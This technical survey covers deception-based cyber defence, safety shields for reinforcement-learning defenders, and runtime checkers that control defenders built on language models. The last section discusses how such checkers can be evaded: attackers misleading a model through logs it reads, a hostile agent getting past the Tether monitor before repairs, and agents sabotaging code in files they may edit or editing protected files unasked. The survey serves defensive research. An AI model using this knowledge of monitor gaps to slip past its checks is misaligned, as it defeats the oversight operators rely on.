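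In the seven-host network, the defender can already stop the attack without deception, but luring the attacker to a decoy lets the defender capture it as well. The strategy computed for a greedy attacker is risky because it may pass through some of the 157 extra positions that are safe only if the attacker is both deceived and greedy. The strategy for a patient attacker stays within positions that are safe against anyone. Its winning region and the region that is safe without deception each contain 17,013 positions, and they must be the same because restricting the attacker never shrinks the winning region. With this strategy, if the deception fails, the defender loses the chance to study the attacker, but the critical hosts remain protected.

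Kulkarni and Fu report a larger gain on a network of six hosts, where the attacker must compromise two hosts without touching a decoy. The defender's winning region has 131 positions when the attacker is informed and 193 when it is deceived. The figures are hard to compare because positions in the second game also record what the attacker believes, so one position in the first game can correspond to several in the second.

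### Choosing where to put the decoys

The decoys in these networks were already in place. A designer with a limited number of decoys must also choose where to put them, and each choice produces a different hypergame. Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives*, found a way to reuse earlier solutions. Any position from which the defender can force the attacker into a decoy can itself be treated as a decoy. To add another decoy, the algorithm combines the region the existing decoys protect with the region the new decoy protects on its own, then works backwards from the combined region.

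Their example has 15 states, four candidate locations (j, k, l and m) and two decoys to place. A decoy at k alone protects four positions, one at m protects three, and one at j or l protects two. Decoys at k and l together protect eight positions, which are the six they protect individually and two more from which every sensible attack runs into the region of one or the other. Adding up the individual counts misses those two positions and favours k and m, with a total of seven.

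In 2024 Kulkarni and colleagues extended the method to two kinds of decoy. A trap looks like an ordinary part of the network, such as a patched flaw that still appears exploitable. A fake target looks like something worth attacking, such as a copy of a data server. A trap catches only attackers who would have gone there anyway, while a fake target also attracts others. They prove that, against a greedy attacker, fake targets protect every position that traps in the same places would. Against an attacker who picks every acceptable move with some probability, the two kinds protect exactly the same positions, and never more than they would against a greedy attacker.

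The algorithm places fake targets first, then traps, each time choosing the location that protects the most positions. On a 7 × 7 grid where a cat guards two pieces of cheese from a mouse, the algorithm solved 85 hypergames to place two decoys, while trying every pair of the 43 available cells would have required solving 903. With the best single trap, the cat could win from 28 per cent of the positions it would otherwise lose, and adding a second trap raised this to 50 per cent.

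Kulkarni and colleagues call this percentage the value of deception, but it also includes rescues that need no deception. In their 12-state example, a fake target at state 7 rescues states 5, 8 and 9, among others. From 8 and 9, the attacker would lose even if it knew about the decoy, because the decoy is a dead end that blocks its way. Only state 5 is safe because of the attacker's false belief. A designer can measure the effect of secrecy by comparing this result with the result for the same network when the attacker knows about the decoy.

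Choosing one decoy at a time can also miss the best combination. In one random graph of 150 states, the algorithm's two fake targets rescued 79 per cent of the lost positions, while another pair would have rescued 81 per cent. The paper states that the algorithm achieves at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result under either of two conditions. The first is that decoys together protect nothing that they do not protect separately, and in that case the guarantee is a standard result. The second condition covers decoys that reinforce each other, and in that case the guarantee can fail. Suppose that most attacks pass through a fork. A decoy on one branch protects almost nothing, since the attacker may take the other, but decoys on both branches stop every attack that passes through the fork. An algorithm that starts with the best single decoy may never try that pair.

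### An attacker who suspects or learns

All of these guarantees assume that the attacker does not know decoys are in use. In the five-position game, an attacker at B who suspects the decoy needs only to move to A and take the database. Kulkarni and colleagues try to prevent suspicion by requiring the defender's moves to look sensible, but their paper does not cover how an attacker behaves after becoming aware of the deception. This requirement also applies only to the defender's moves, so an attacker could still notice something odd about the server itself. In the model, an attacker who reaches a decoy never leaves it.

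Still, a defender who is already in a losing position has no guarantee of safety to give up, so deception is worth trying there even if the assumptions behind it are doubtful. Deception is dangerous when the defender leaves a position that is safe against every attacker for one that is safe only if the attacker is deceived.

*Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) covers games in which the opponent learns during play. One player tries to capture two flags on a 5 × 5 grid and, instead of decoys, has hidden abilities to jump walls and cut fences. The opponent learns of each ability when the player uses it. Every position includes the opponent's current belief about these abilities, so the algorithm can work out when using one is worth revealing it.

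If the player must be certain of winning within a finite number of moves, deception does not help. The opponent's good moves always look good to it, as they do to the patient attacker, so it may happen to choose them every time. If the player only needs to win with probability one, with no limit on how long it takes, deception lets it win from 237 of the 255 positions it would lose from against an informed opponent. This result assumes that the opponent chooses every move that looks safe with nonzero probability and so eventually makes the fatal one, which a cautious opponent that always makes the same sound move would never do. Kulkarni and Fu leave hidden security measures in real networks to future work.

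*Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) adds a mechanism that warns the deceiving agent when its model of the opponent may be wrong. The warning helps only if the agent still has a safe reply. In the five-position game, the first sign of an error in the model would be the attacker's move from B to A, and the attacker takes the database on its next move.

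*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies how to mislead a robot to a decoy goal through its sensors. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) comes closer to the problem of suspicion, because its attacker knows that only one of several candidate assets is real. The defender divides its resources among the assets over time, and the attacker tries to infer from this allocation which asset is real while moving towards it. Resources allocated to a decoy can mislead the attacker for a while, which gives the defender time to reinforce the real asset.

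## The case for training the defender and checking it against hard constraints

To derive a defence, someone must first write down what the attacker can do and, if the defence uses decoys, what the attacker believes and how patient it is. Alternatively, the defender can learn from experience how to act, and someone only has to write down what it must never do.

The argument for training the defender and checking it against hard constraints is that good defence is hard to describe, while the rules that limit it are short. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an agent for networks that control physical equipment, such as a power grid. Detectors give each device a risk score, and the agent restores any device whose score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the agent wipes healthy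 devices, and if it is too high, intruders stay. The best threshold depends on how stealthy the attacker is and how many detectors are running, and nobody knows the formula for it. In contrast, a limit on the detectors' energy use can be written in one line.

An operator can also swap one neural network for another and keep the same shield, because the shield depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs, a model of the environment and the specification, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out.

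### Checking a finished policy

A trained policy is usually a neural network, and proofs about the network itself become impractical as it grows. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat the network as a black box instead. They begin with a Markov decision process of the environment and query the policy in the initial state for the probability of each action. They add every state that those actions can lead to, query the policy there too, and continue until no new states appear. Since the policy now settles every choice, the result is a Markov chain, in which each move from one state to another has a fixed probability:

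P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T is the transition function of the decision process. In Gross and Spieker's example, the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a particular state with probability 0.2, so the chain has a transition to that state with probability 0.06. A model checker can then compute the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state.

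Suppose that a trained agent guards a single machine. While the machine is clean, an intruder gets in with probability 0.1 per step. Once the intruder is in, the agent restores the machine with probability 0.8, which always works. Otherwise it waits, and the machine is lost for good. If cₙ and iₙ are the chances of losing the machine within n steps, starting from "clean" and from "intruded", then c₀ = i₀ = 0 and

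cₙ = 0.9 cₙ₋₁ + 0.1 iₙ₋₁,

iₙ = 0.8 cₙ₋₁ + 0.2.

| Steps | Chance of loss from clean | Chance of loss from intruded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 5.58% | 23.04% |

The chance of loss over four steps is 5.58 per cent, which an operator might accept, but it grows to about 84 per cent over 100 steps and tends to 1 as the number of steps increases. (In the limit c = 0.9c + 0.1i, so c = i, and then i = 0.8i + 0.2 gives i = 1.) On average the machine lasts 55 steps. For this agent, a requirement such as "the chance of loss must stay below 6 per cent" therefore needs to state the number of steps it covers.

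The example also shows why the check must include the agent's less likely choices. A faster method follows only the most probable action in each state. Here that action is to restore the machine, so the faster method would calculate a zero chance of loss. Gross and Spieker found the same error in a test based on a video game in which a climber dodges falling objects. The faster method gave a collision probability of 0, while the full method gave 1. The full method needed 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

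This method is limited by the number of reachable states, not the size of the neural network. States and actions must be discrete, and the policy must choose each action using only the current state. If a defender remembers earlier alerts, the engineer has to include that memory in the state, which multiplies the number of states. The result applies only to the policy as checked, so an agent that keeps learning after deployment needs a new check. If the probability is too high, the engineer knows that the agent needs more training, but the check does not repair the agent.

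### Checking each action during learning

Dutta and colleagues put the check inside the learning loop. Their agent chooses among 14 broad actions, such as slightly raising the share of detectors that run. Before the agent executes one, an SMT solver searches for a concrete plan that carries it out and satisfies the rules. In their experiment, the rules require expected energy use to stay within a limit and every device to have a minimum number of detectors running.

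Suppose device A has detectors that use 2 and 4 units of energy, and device B has detectors that use 3 and 5. Each device must run at least one detector, and total energy use cannot exceed 8 units. If the agent proposes to run three detectors, the solver finds no plan, because even the cheapest three use 9 units. The agent then receives a penalty and chooses again within the same time step. The network stays as it was, so the agent learns that the action is forbidden without carrying it out.

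Some rules depend on facts that are known only after the agent acts. The agent learns for certain whether a device was compromised only after restoring it, and actual energy use can differ from the forecast. A second check therefore runs after execution and penalises the agent if actual energy use or the loss from restoring healthy devices exceeds what the operator can tolerate. This check can detect a violation but not prevent it, and the penalty can only make a repeat less likely. The architecture can therefore guarantee only the rules checked beforehand, one of which limits expected rather than actual energy use, although Dutta and colleagues conclude that it guarantees all the requirements. They also propose moving rules to the later check when there are too many to verify in time, but the architecture could then no longer prevent violations of those rules.

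The agent can add constraints of its own. If cutting a particular connection always causes an intolerable loss, it adds a constraint against cutting that connection. Since a single bad outcome may be chance, it waits for a fixed number of similar events, which means the loss has to occur several times first. Dutta and colleagues leave open how confident the agent should be before it adds a constraint.

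When an action breaks no rule, the agent receives the reward

R = −b · C_r − d · C_i + H_t · I_w − H_g · C_v,

where d is the number of devices restored and b is the number of those that were healthy. H_t is 1 if the attack has ended, and H_g is 1 if the attacker has reached its goal. The other symbols are fixed costs and one incentive, I_w, for ending the attack. Restoring five devices of which two were healthy thus costs 2C_r + 5C_i, and the agent comes out ahead only if this ends the attack and the incentive exceeds the cost.

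Dutta and colleagues tested the agent on simulated systems with 100 and 200 devices. An attacker spreads from device to device and wins by holding half of them, while the agent wins by removing it from every device. The first of three attackers spreads at random, the second spreads more slowly but keeps its risk scores low, and the third is both stealthy and fast. The trained agent won in 99 per cent of cases. It removed the fast, stealthy attacker within 25 to 27 steps, and the others almost always within 100. The agent earned 17 to 70 per cent more reward when its actions were checked before execution.

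The gain in reward suggests that blocking bad actions early also helps the agent learn. The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence about the rules, because it measures wins against three scripted attackers. Dutta and colleagues do not report how often the later check found a violation, which would show how well the agent followed the rules that the solver could not check in advance.

### Shields around a learner

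The solver examines one action at a time, so it can approve an action that breaks no rule now but makes a later violation unavoidable. A shield blocks such actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* placed a shield around a learner, using the backward computation for safety games to find the actions to remove. The shield works during and after training, and in most of the paper's experiments the learner performed better with it. According to the paper, the main downside is that a shield needs an approximate model of the environment. The paper argues that this is unavoidable, because if the allowed actions depend on the state, something has to specify how.

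In the single-machine example, a shield would remove "wait" whenever an intruder is present, and the chance of loss would fall from 1 to 0. But suppose that restoring fails once in a thousand attempts. Every action then carries some risk of eventual loss, and a shield that tolerates no risk has nothing left to permit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore used probabilities of violation to decide which actions to allow. A common version today computes

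risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The risk of an action is thus the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits the action if this risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

Until recently, using such a shield took expertise in both formal methods and machine learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes the risks from a model and connects the shield to standard training software. A "pre-shield" hides forbidden actions from the agent. A "post-shield" replaces a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns,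 because the outcome the agent sees may come from an action it did not choose.

The library can also treat another player as an adversary who always makes the worst move for the agent. Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a small grid with a patrolling opponent. An agent with a zero-risk shield soon learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding capture. An agent without a shield never learned to avoid the opponent and was caught repeatedly throughout training. On a second grid, with slippery ground next to lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent rarely fell in.

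These environments are small, and the library has to list every state. It also needs a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model. On a grid, the agent's coordinates are enough, but on a computer network the function would have to determine which machines the attacker controls. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) handles hidden states by tracking every state the environment could be in.

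### Why tolerated risk weakens the guarantee

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and leaving a vulnerable service on carries a 4 per cent risk of loss per step, while switching it off is always safe. The shield lets the agent leave the service on at every step, and after 20 steps the chance of loss is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

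Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this kind of shield does not guarantee any limit on overall risk. In one of their tests, on managing a device's power, the chance of reaching a bad state was meant to be at most 1 per cent. An older type of probabilistic shield allowed practically every choice, and the chance was 47.9 per cent, the same as with no shield.

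They also prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. Their counterexample has five states and can be translated into network terms. An alert comes from machine A or machine B, with equal probability. The agent can restore the machine or wait, and waiting is certain to lose the data. The operator accepts up to a 50 per cent chance of loss. The agent stays within that limit if it waits on one machine and restores the other, but not if it waits on both.

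Now suppose the alert comes from A and the agent chooses to wait. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done with an alert from B. If it blocks the agent, it may interfere with a safe one. If it lets the agent wait on A, it must block waiting on B, which interferes with an agent that waits only on B. When the tolerated risk is zero, this conflict disappears, and the classical shield prevents every violation without blocking a safe agent.

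Heck and colleagues therefore study several compromises:

- An optimistic shield is built as if the agent would act as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. In the example it permits waiting on both machines, so it can exceed the limit.
- A pessimistic shield is built on the opposite assumption. It always keeps to the limit but forbids waiting on either machine, and in their tests it permitted no more than a classical shield.
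- A "saturated" shield keeps to the limit and permits so much that adding any further policy would break it. One such shield permits waiting on A but not on B, and another does the reverse.

To get close to a saturated shield, the method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice to the shield if the most dangerous agent the enlarged shield would permit stays within the risk limit. The order of the log matters because whichever risky choice comes first uses up the tolerated risk.

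The shield can also start to permit more actions while the agent is in use, as long as it changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could permit waiting on A as soon as an alert came from A, then permit waiting on B as soon as one came from B. Each enlarged shield would be safe by itself, but the agent could wait on both, which is unsafe, without being stopped.

The table shows their results for an agent that steers a delivery drone and pursues reward without regard to safety. The limit on the chance of reaching a bad state is 20 per cent.

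| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Classical, no tolerated risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Older probabilistic shield | 24.0% | practically all |
| Built while the agent works | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The constructed shields permit two to three times as many choices as the classical one and still keep to the limit. A shield without memory loses most of this advantage because it does not record how much risk the agent has already taken. Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, which is fast enough for practical use. All of the shields require the complete decision process, including its probabilities.

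### Learning the probabilities

A network defender rarely knows those probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the designer knows which states can follow which. Their system records what happens during training, estimates a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the threshold is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it.

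A robust shield can keep the agent from learning that some actions are safe, because the ranges are at first so wide that almost every action looks dangerous and the agent never collects the data that would narrow them. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent ignore the shield on one step in twenty, on average, and choose at random from all the actions. This helped in two of their five environments. On a live network, however, it would mean taking random defensive actions that no rule has filtered.

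*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids such steps by sampling transitions before training starts. The samples give ranges that contain the true transition probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. If the ranges do contain them, the shield is safe both while the agent learns and afterwards. With more samples, the agent can approach the best reward that safety allows. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a strict guarantee of the same kind when the probabilities relevant to safety are known.

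These results are compatible with the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, which concerns a filter that must not interfere with any safe agent. If the agent trains inside the shield, keeping the best safe policy available is enough.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) sets a budget for the risk of a wrong estimate. The shield starts out strict and loosens as the system infers the unknown quantities, until the budget runs out. If each training episode has its own budget, the bound on the risk over all of training is that budget multiplied by the number of episodes, so a budget of one in a million gives a bound of 1 per cent after 10,000 episodes.

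### What each check guarantees

The methods differ in how much of the future they cover, and those that cover more of it need a fuller model.

| Method | What it guarantees | What model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking after training | The exact chance of a violation in the model, for one fixed policy | All reachable states, with probabilities that include the attacker's habits |
| SMT check before an action | The action breaks none of the listed rules, as far as its effects are predictable | Formulas for the rules and for the action's immediate effects |
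| Check after an action | Nothing in advance; it detects violations | Measurements of what happened |
| Shield with no tolerated risk | No violation, whatever the attacker does within the model | Which states can follow which, but no probabilities |
| Shield with tolerated risk | A limit on the risk of each action, or in some designs on the whole run | Probabilities, or ranges estimated from data |

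If a defender's rules, such as an energy limit, concern only the next action, the solver's check before execution is enough and is the easiest to set up. A rule that the database and its backup must never both be compromised needs a shield, because the decisive mistake may come several moves before the rule is broken. Model checking is still useful for agents that have a shield, because it can measure the overall risk that remains despite a limit on each action.

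None of these methods makes a defender good at its job. Hsain and Almuhammadi found this when they trained an attacker and a defender inside a shield. They first rewarded the defender for each clean host and the attacker for each compromised one. Both agents reached a state that suited them and then did nothing indefinitely, which broke no rule. The agents began to compete only after new rewards made one side's gain the other's loss.

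### How much room a shield leaves

Critics of shields object that the learner may never discover the best defence, because the shield keeps it out of the situations where it would do so. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that this can make an agent too conservative.

The clearest measurement comes from Brorholt and colleagues, in one of whose environments an agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Without a shield, the trained agent earned 30.35 points on average but crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, even though it was penalised for crashing throughout training. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 points and crashed in 4.5 per cent of episodes. With a shield computed from estimates, it earned 8.27 points and crashed in about 4 per cent.

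The first drop in reward, from 30.35 to 19.86, comes mostly from the rule itself, since the unshielded agent earned its extra points by crashing almost every time. The second drop supports the objection, because the two shields were about equally safe, so the gap of nearly 12 points between them comes from not knowing the probabilities. Better data could close part of that gap, but a cautious shield slows the collection of that data.

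The designer can also make a shield less strict by having it look fewer steps ahead. In the same environment, with estimated probabilities, this had a large effect:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Average reward | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The trade-off can be abrupt. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and ended in an unsafe state in 40.1 per cent of episodes. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road every time. An attacker who stays quiet for weeks after breaking in creates the same problem for a defender whose shield looks only a few hours ahead.

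More caution does not always make an agent safer either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance test, a robust shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found. Other routes may have been safer, but the agent had tried them less often, so their estimated risks were higher.

In network defence, the evidence on how much choice a shield leaves the defender comes from small models. Hsain and Almuhammadi found that, in their 90 random networks, the share of actions the shield permits falls steeply as the number of links grows (rank correlation −0.87). The objection is therefore stronger for densely connected networks. But the variants of the five-host network that they tested showed that the share of permitted actions is a poor guide to the quality of the defence.

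Researchers have made opposite suggestions about when to give the learner more room. The survey proposes a strict shield early in training, lifted gradually as the agent's policy becomes safe. Brorholt and colleagues imagine starting with an optimistic shield, to encourage exploration, and tightening it later. Their order suits a simulator, where violations during training do no harm, and it leaves the agent with its strictest shield at the end. The survey's order protects a live network while the agent is least experienced, but removing the shield also removes its guarantee, so the operator then has to rely on what the agent has learned.

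## Checking the actions of defenders built on language models

The trained defenders of the previous section choose from a fixed list of actions, which a shield can filter. A defender built on a large language model may instead write its own commands. There are more than 10³⁹ possible 20-character commands, and a single command can start a script that performs hundreds of operations. The model's choice also depends on all the text it has read, including logs that an attacker can write to. An engineer therefore cannot use Gross and Spieker's method of listing the agent's states and querying the policy in each one. Engineers who want a guarantee rely on runtime enforcement by a checker between the model and the network, without proving anything about the model itself.

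### A report form instead of a command line

In *PocketAgents*, the language model investigates an alert by sending read-only queries to a log store, then fills in a report. The model never runs a command; a deterministic program decides whether the report leads to an action. An engineer adds a new agent by writing three files. The manifest lists the alerts that start the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain, and limits on how much log data it may read. The prompt contains instructions for the investigation. A context file holds facts about the site, such as which subnets to trust and what each machine is for.

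The design has three tests for a report:

1. It parses and contains every required field in the right type, including a yes-or-no field that confirms an attack.
2. The action it requests is on the manifest's list.
3. The machine or address it names appeared in the logs that the agent read.

The program applies the first two before it acts, but the third has so far only been measured on the recorded runs. The attacker may influence the logs but is assumed to have no access to the manifest or the checking program, so misleading the model can at worst trigger an action on the list. In the experiments, the only action on the list was blocking a network endpoint. This limits the damage, but blocking the wrong endpoint can still cut off a service that many people use.

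The trials ran on Perry, a cyber-deception testbed that emulates the machines, carries out the attack and records the outcome. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware campaign that hit Colonial Pipeline, by spreading between machines, opening a channel to a control server and stealing files. One agent looked for the control server and the other looked for stolen data being sent out. Half of the 36 planned runs never reached the agent because the model provider rejected the request, which left 18 runs.

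| Model | Attacks contained by the control-server agent | Attacks contained by the stolen-data agent | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | One missing report |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Three missing reports, one decision not to act |

In the 13 successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, the attack stayed on one machine, and no files left the network. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. Four of these trials failed because the model analysed the attack but did not include the required report in its last message. Claude 3.5 Haiku had produced eight report objects earlier in the session, but the program counts only the final message, because later analysis may have changed the agent's conclusion. In the fifth failure, GPT-4o mini filed a valid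 report that did not confirm any malware, so it triggered no block.

No model asked for an action outside the permitted list, so no request was rejected. Every failure in these trials was a failure to act. The agents blocked only endpoints that belonged to the attacker, but all 18 trials contained an attack, so the trials do not measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic. The trials also did not compare the agents with the same models working without the report form.

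Even with the checks, one successful run depended on the model choosing the right traffic to block. GPT-5.2 found two streams of traffic from a web server to the same address. The stream on port 9200 belonged to the site's own monitoring, and the one on port 8888 belonged to the attacker. The model requested a block on port 8888 only. If it had specified port 9200 instead, its report would still have passed all three tests, because the fields would have been complete, the action permitted and the endpoint present in the logs. The manifest cannot yet express an exception for shared services of this kind.

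### Running the command first

A report form suits a defender whose actions engineers can foresee. Cleaning up a machine after a break-in often takes commands that nobody listed in advance, and a checker that reads only the text of a command cannot tell what a script will do. If it lets the script run to find out, the damage may already be done. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address this problem for coding agents, though any agent with a command line has it. Their system handles each command in four steps:

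1. The command runs in a sandbox, where its changes to files go into a temporary layer and a proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file or contact another machine. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. A policy checks these actions against the current security labels of the files and of the agent.
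4. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

The labels let the checker take earlier actions into account. Suppose an inventory of servers is labelled "sensitive" and a status report is labelled "public". The agent may upload the report. It may then copy the inventory into the report, but this makes the report sensitive, so Tether refuses the same upload command when the agent repeats it. Sistla and colleagues point out that stateless policy engines such as Cedar and OpenShell cannot make this distinction, because they check each action separately. Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about past calls, but it does not label files.

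Write T for the label of everything the agent has read and σ(f) for the label of file f, and let ⊔ pick the more restrictive of two labels. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main updates are:

- read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
- write f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
- copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

Copying a file leaves T unchanged because the data never passes through the language model. The agent may upload f to an outside site only if T ⊔ σ(f) is "public", so an attacker can't get around the check by first copying the data through a series of temporary files.

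### What Lean proves and what the tracer observes

The policy is a program in Lean, a language that supports machine-checked proofs. The policy used in the experiments has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues prove that it maintains seven invariants over any sequence of abstract actions, however long. One is that secret data never leaves the local machines. Another is that an agent that has read untrusted data can no longer gain administrator rights. They used a language model to find the proofs, but this does not weaken the proofs, because Lean checks every step.

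These theorems cover abstract actions, and none shows that the tracer translates a real command into the right ones. The evidence for that step comes from observation and testing. When the tracer cannot determine what a program did with some data, it defaults to the worst case. For example, it treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied the first into the second. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on generated workflows, then had a hostile agent attack the whole system. The agent got past the first version in 40 per cent of attempts, and in none after two rounds of repairs.

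On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). In 50 of these false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, a command such as a search through every folder had opened files marked secret or sensitive. Sistla and colleagues also tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each command. It stopped 91.6 per cent of the attacks and 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. With the policy written into its instructions, Auto Mode stopped 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but only 89.2 per cent of the attacks.

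Tether's own false-alarm rate may be somewhat too low, because its designers refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks. Even at 4.7 per cent, an operator would see about 47 false alarms for each attack if one task in a thousand were an attack. The perfect detection rate also applies only to attacks that Tether can model. According to Sistla and colleagues, no formal monitor can judge 28.2 per cent of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1 per cent on the other, because doing so requires understanding what the agent wrote. For example, an agent that sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data flows. A further 36.3 and 71.5 per cent of runs, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block but cannot yet analyse.

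This policy would be a particular problem for a network defender, which must read logs and files that an intruder may have written and then act with administrator rights. Under the second invariant above, reading the first untrusted log would bar it from gaining those rights. The designer would have to add an action that marks data as trusted after some check. Such actions are standard in systems of this type, and Sistla and colleagues left them out only because their benchmark policy did not need them. The guarantee would then depend on how reliable that check is. The sandbox also covers only the agent's own machine. If the agent asks a firewall elsewhere to cut off a server, Tether can hold the request and then forward or block it, but it cannot test in advance what the firewall will do.

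### Verifying the policy beforehand, or steering the model as it writes

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do the proving before the agent starts work. A user states a rule in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action, together with conditions that the function must satisfy. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

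{P} f {Q},

which means that if condition P holds when the function f starts, condition Q holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each of the agent's actions.

The proof does not cover two steps that rely on a language model. First, a language model writes the conditions, so the user has to confirm that they express the rule, a problem discussed in a later section. Second, while the agent is working, a language model reads the agent's messages and fills in the function's inputs. If it extracts the wrong address, the function's answer will be about the wrong machine, even though the function has been verified.

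On a benchmark of attacks against agents in fields such as finance, VeriGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 51.9 per cent to zero with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simpler guardrail, which asks a language model whether each action complies, also reached zero, but the agent completed 40.2 per cent of its tasks under it, compared with 63.3 per cent under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the last stage, formal verification. Measuring what the proof adds would therefore require cases that the benchmark lacks.

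Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the model is still writing. Its rules concern the order of actions. A defender's rule might be

Before(restore(h), True, snapshot(h′), h = h′),

so that the agent must save a copy of a machine's disk for investigators before it restores that machine. When the model proposes an action, an SMT solver checks whether the actions so far, the new one and the rules can all hold together. If they cannot, Agent-C discards the proposal before anything runs and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can back up to the name of the action and resample from there. With models that run on a company's servers, it has to prompt again from the start.

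Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 37.8 per cent without any guardrail and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

Agent-C also has a rule form called After, which could require the agent to restore every machine it isolates. The solver accepts the isolation because a later restore could still satisfy the rule, but it does not model the possibility that the restore might fail or that the attacker might prevent it. A shield computed from a safety game is stricter because it allows an action only if the defender can stay safe whatever the attacker does. If the model ends its session with a machine still isolated, Agent-C records an error. The theorem that runs comply with the rules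 covers only runs that end without an error.

### Why "never" is easier than "eventually"

This limit holds for any gate, meaning a checker that can only pass or refuse actions. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies a gate can enforce and sets two requirements. The gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it passes never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never interferes with an agent that complies. Without the second requirement, a gate that refuses everything would enforce any prohibition.

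Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements for exactly those safety policies whose violations it can recognise as they happen. To enforce a prohibition, the gate records the actions taken so far and refuses any new action that would complete a violation. It can always refuse, because a refusal adds no action to the record and so cannot break the prohibition.

A gate that must immediately allow or block each action cannot enforce the rule that every isolated machine must eventually be reconnected. If it allows an isolation, the agent may never reconnect the machine, but blocking the isolation would obstruct an agent that would have reconnected it. Ray's example, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, has the same structure. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but holding an isolation until the reconnection arrives would defeat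 the purpose of isolating the machine. Letting the gate substitute one action for another does not enlarge the class of policies it can enforce.

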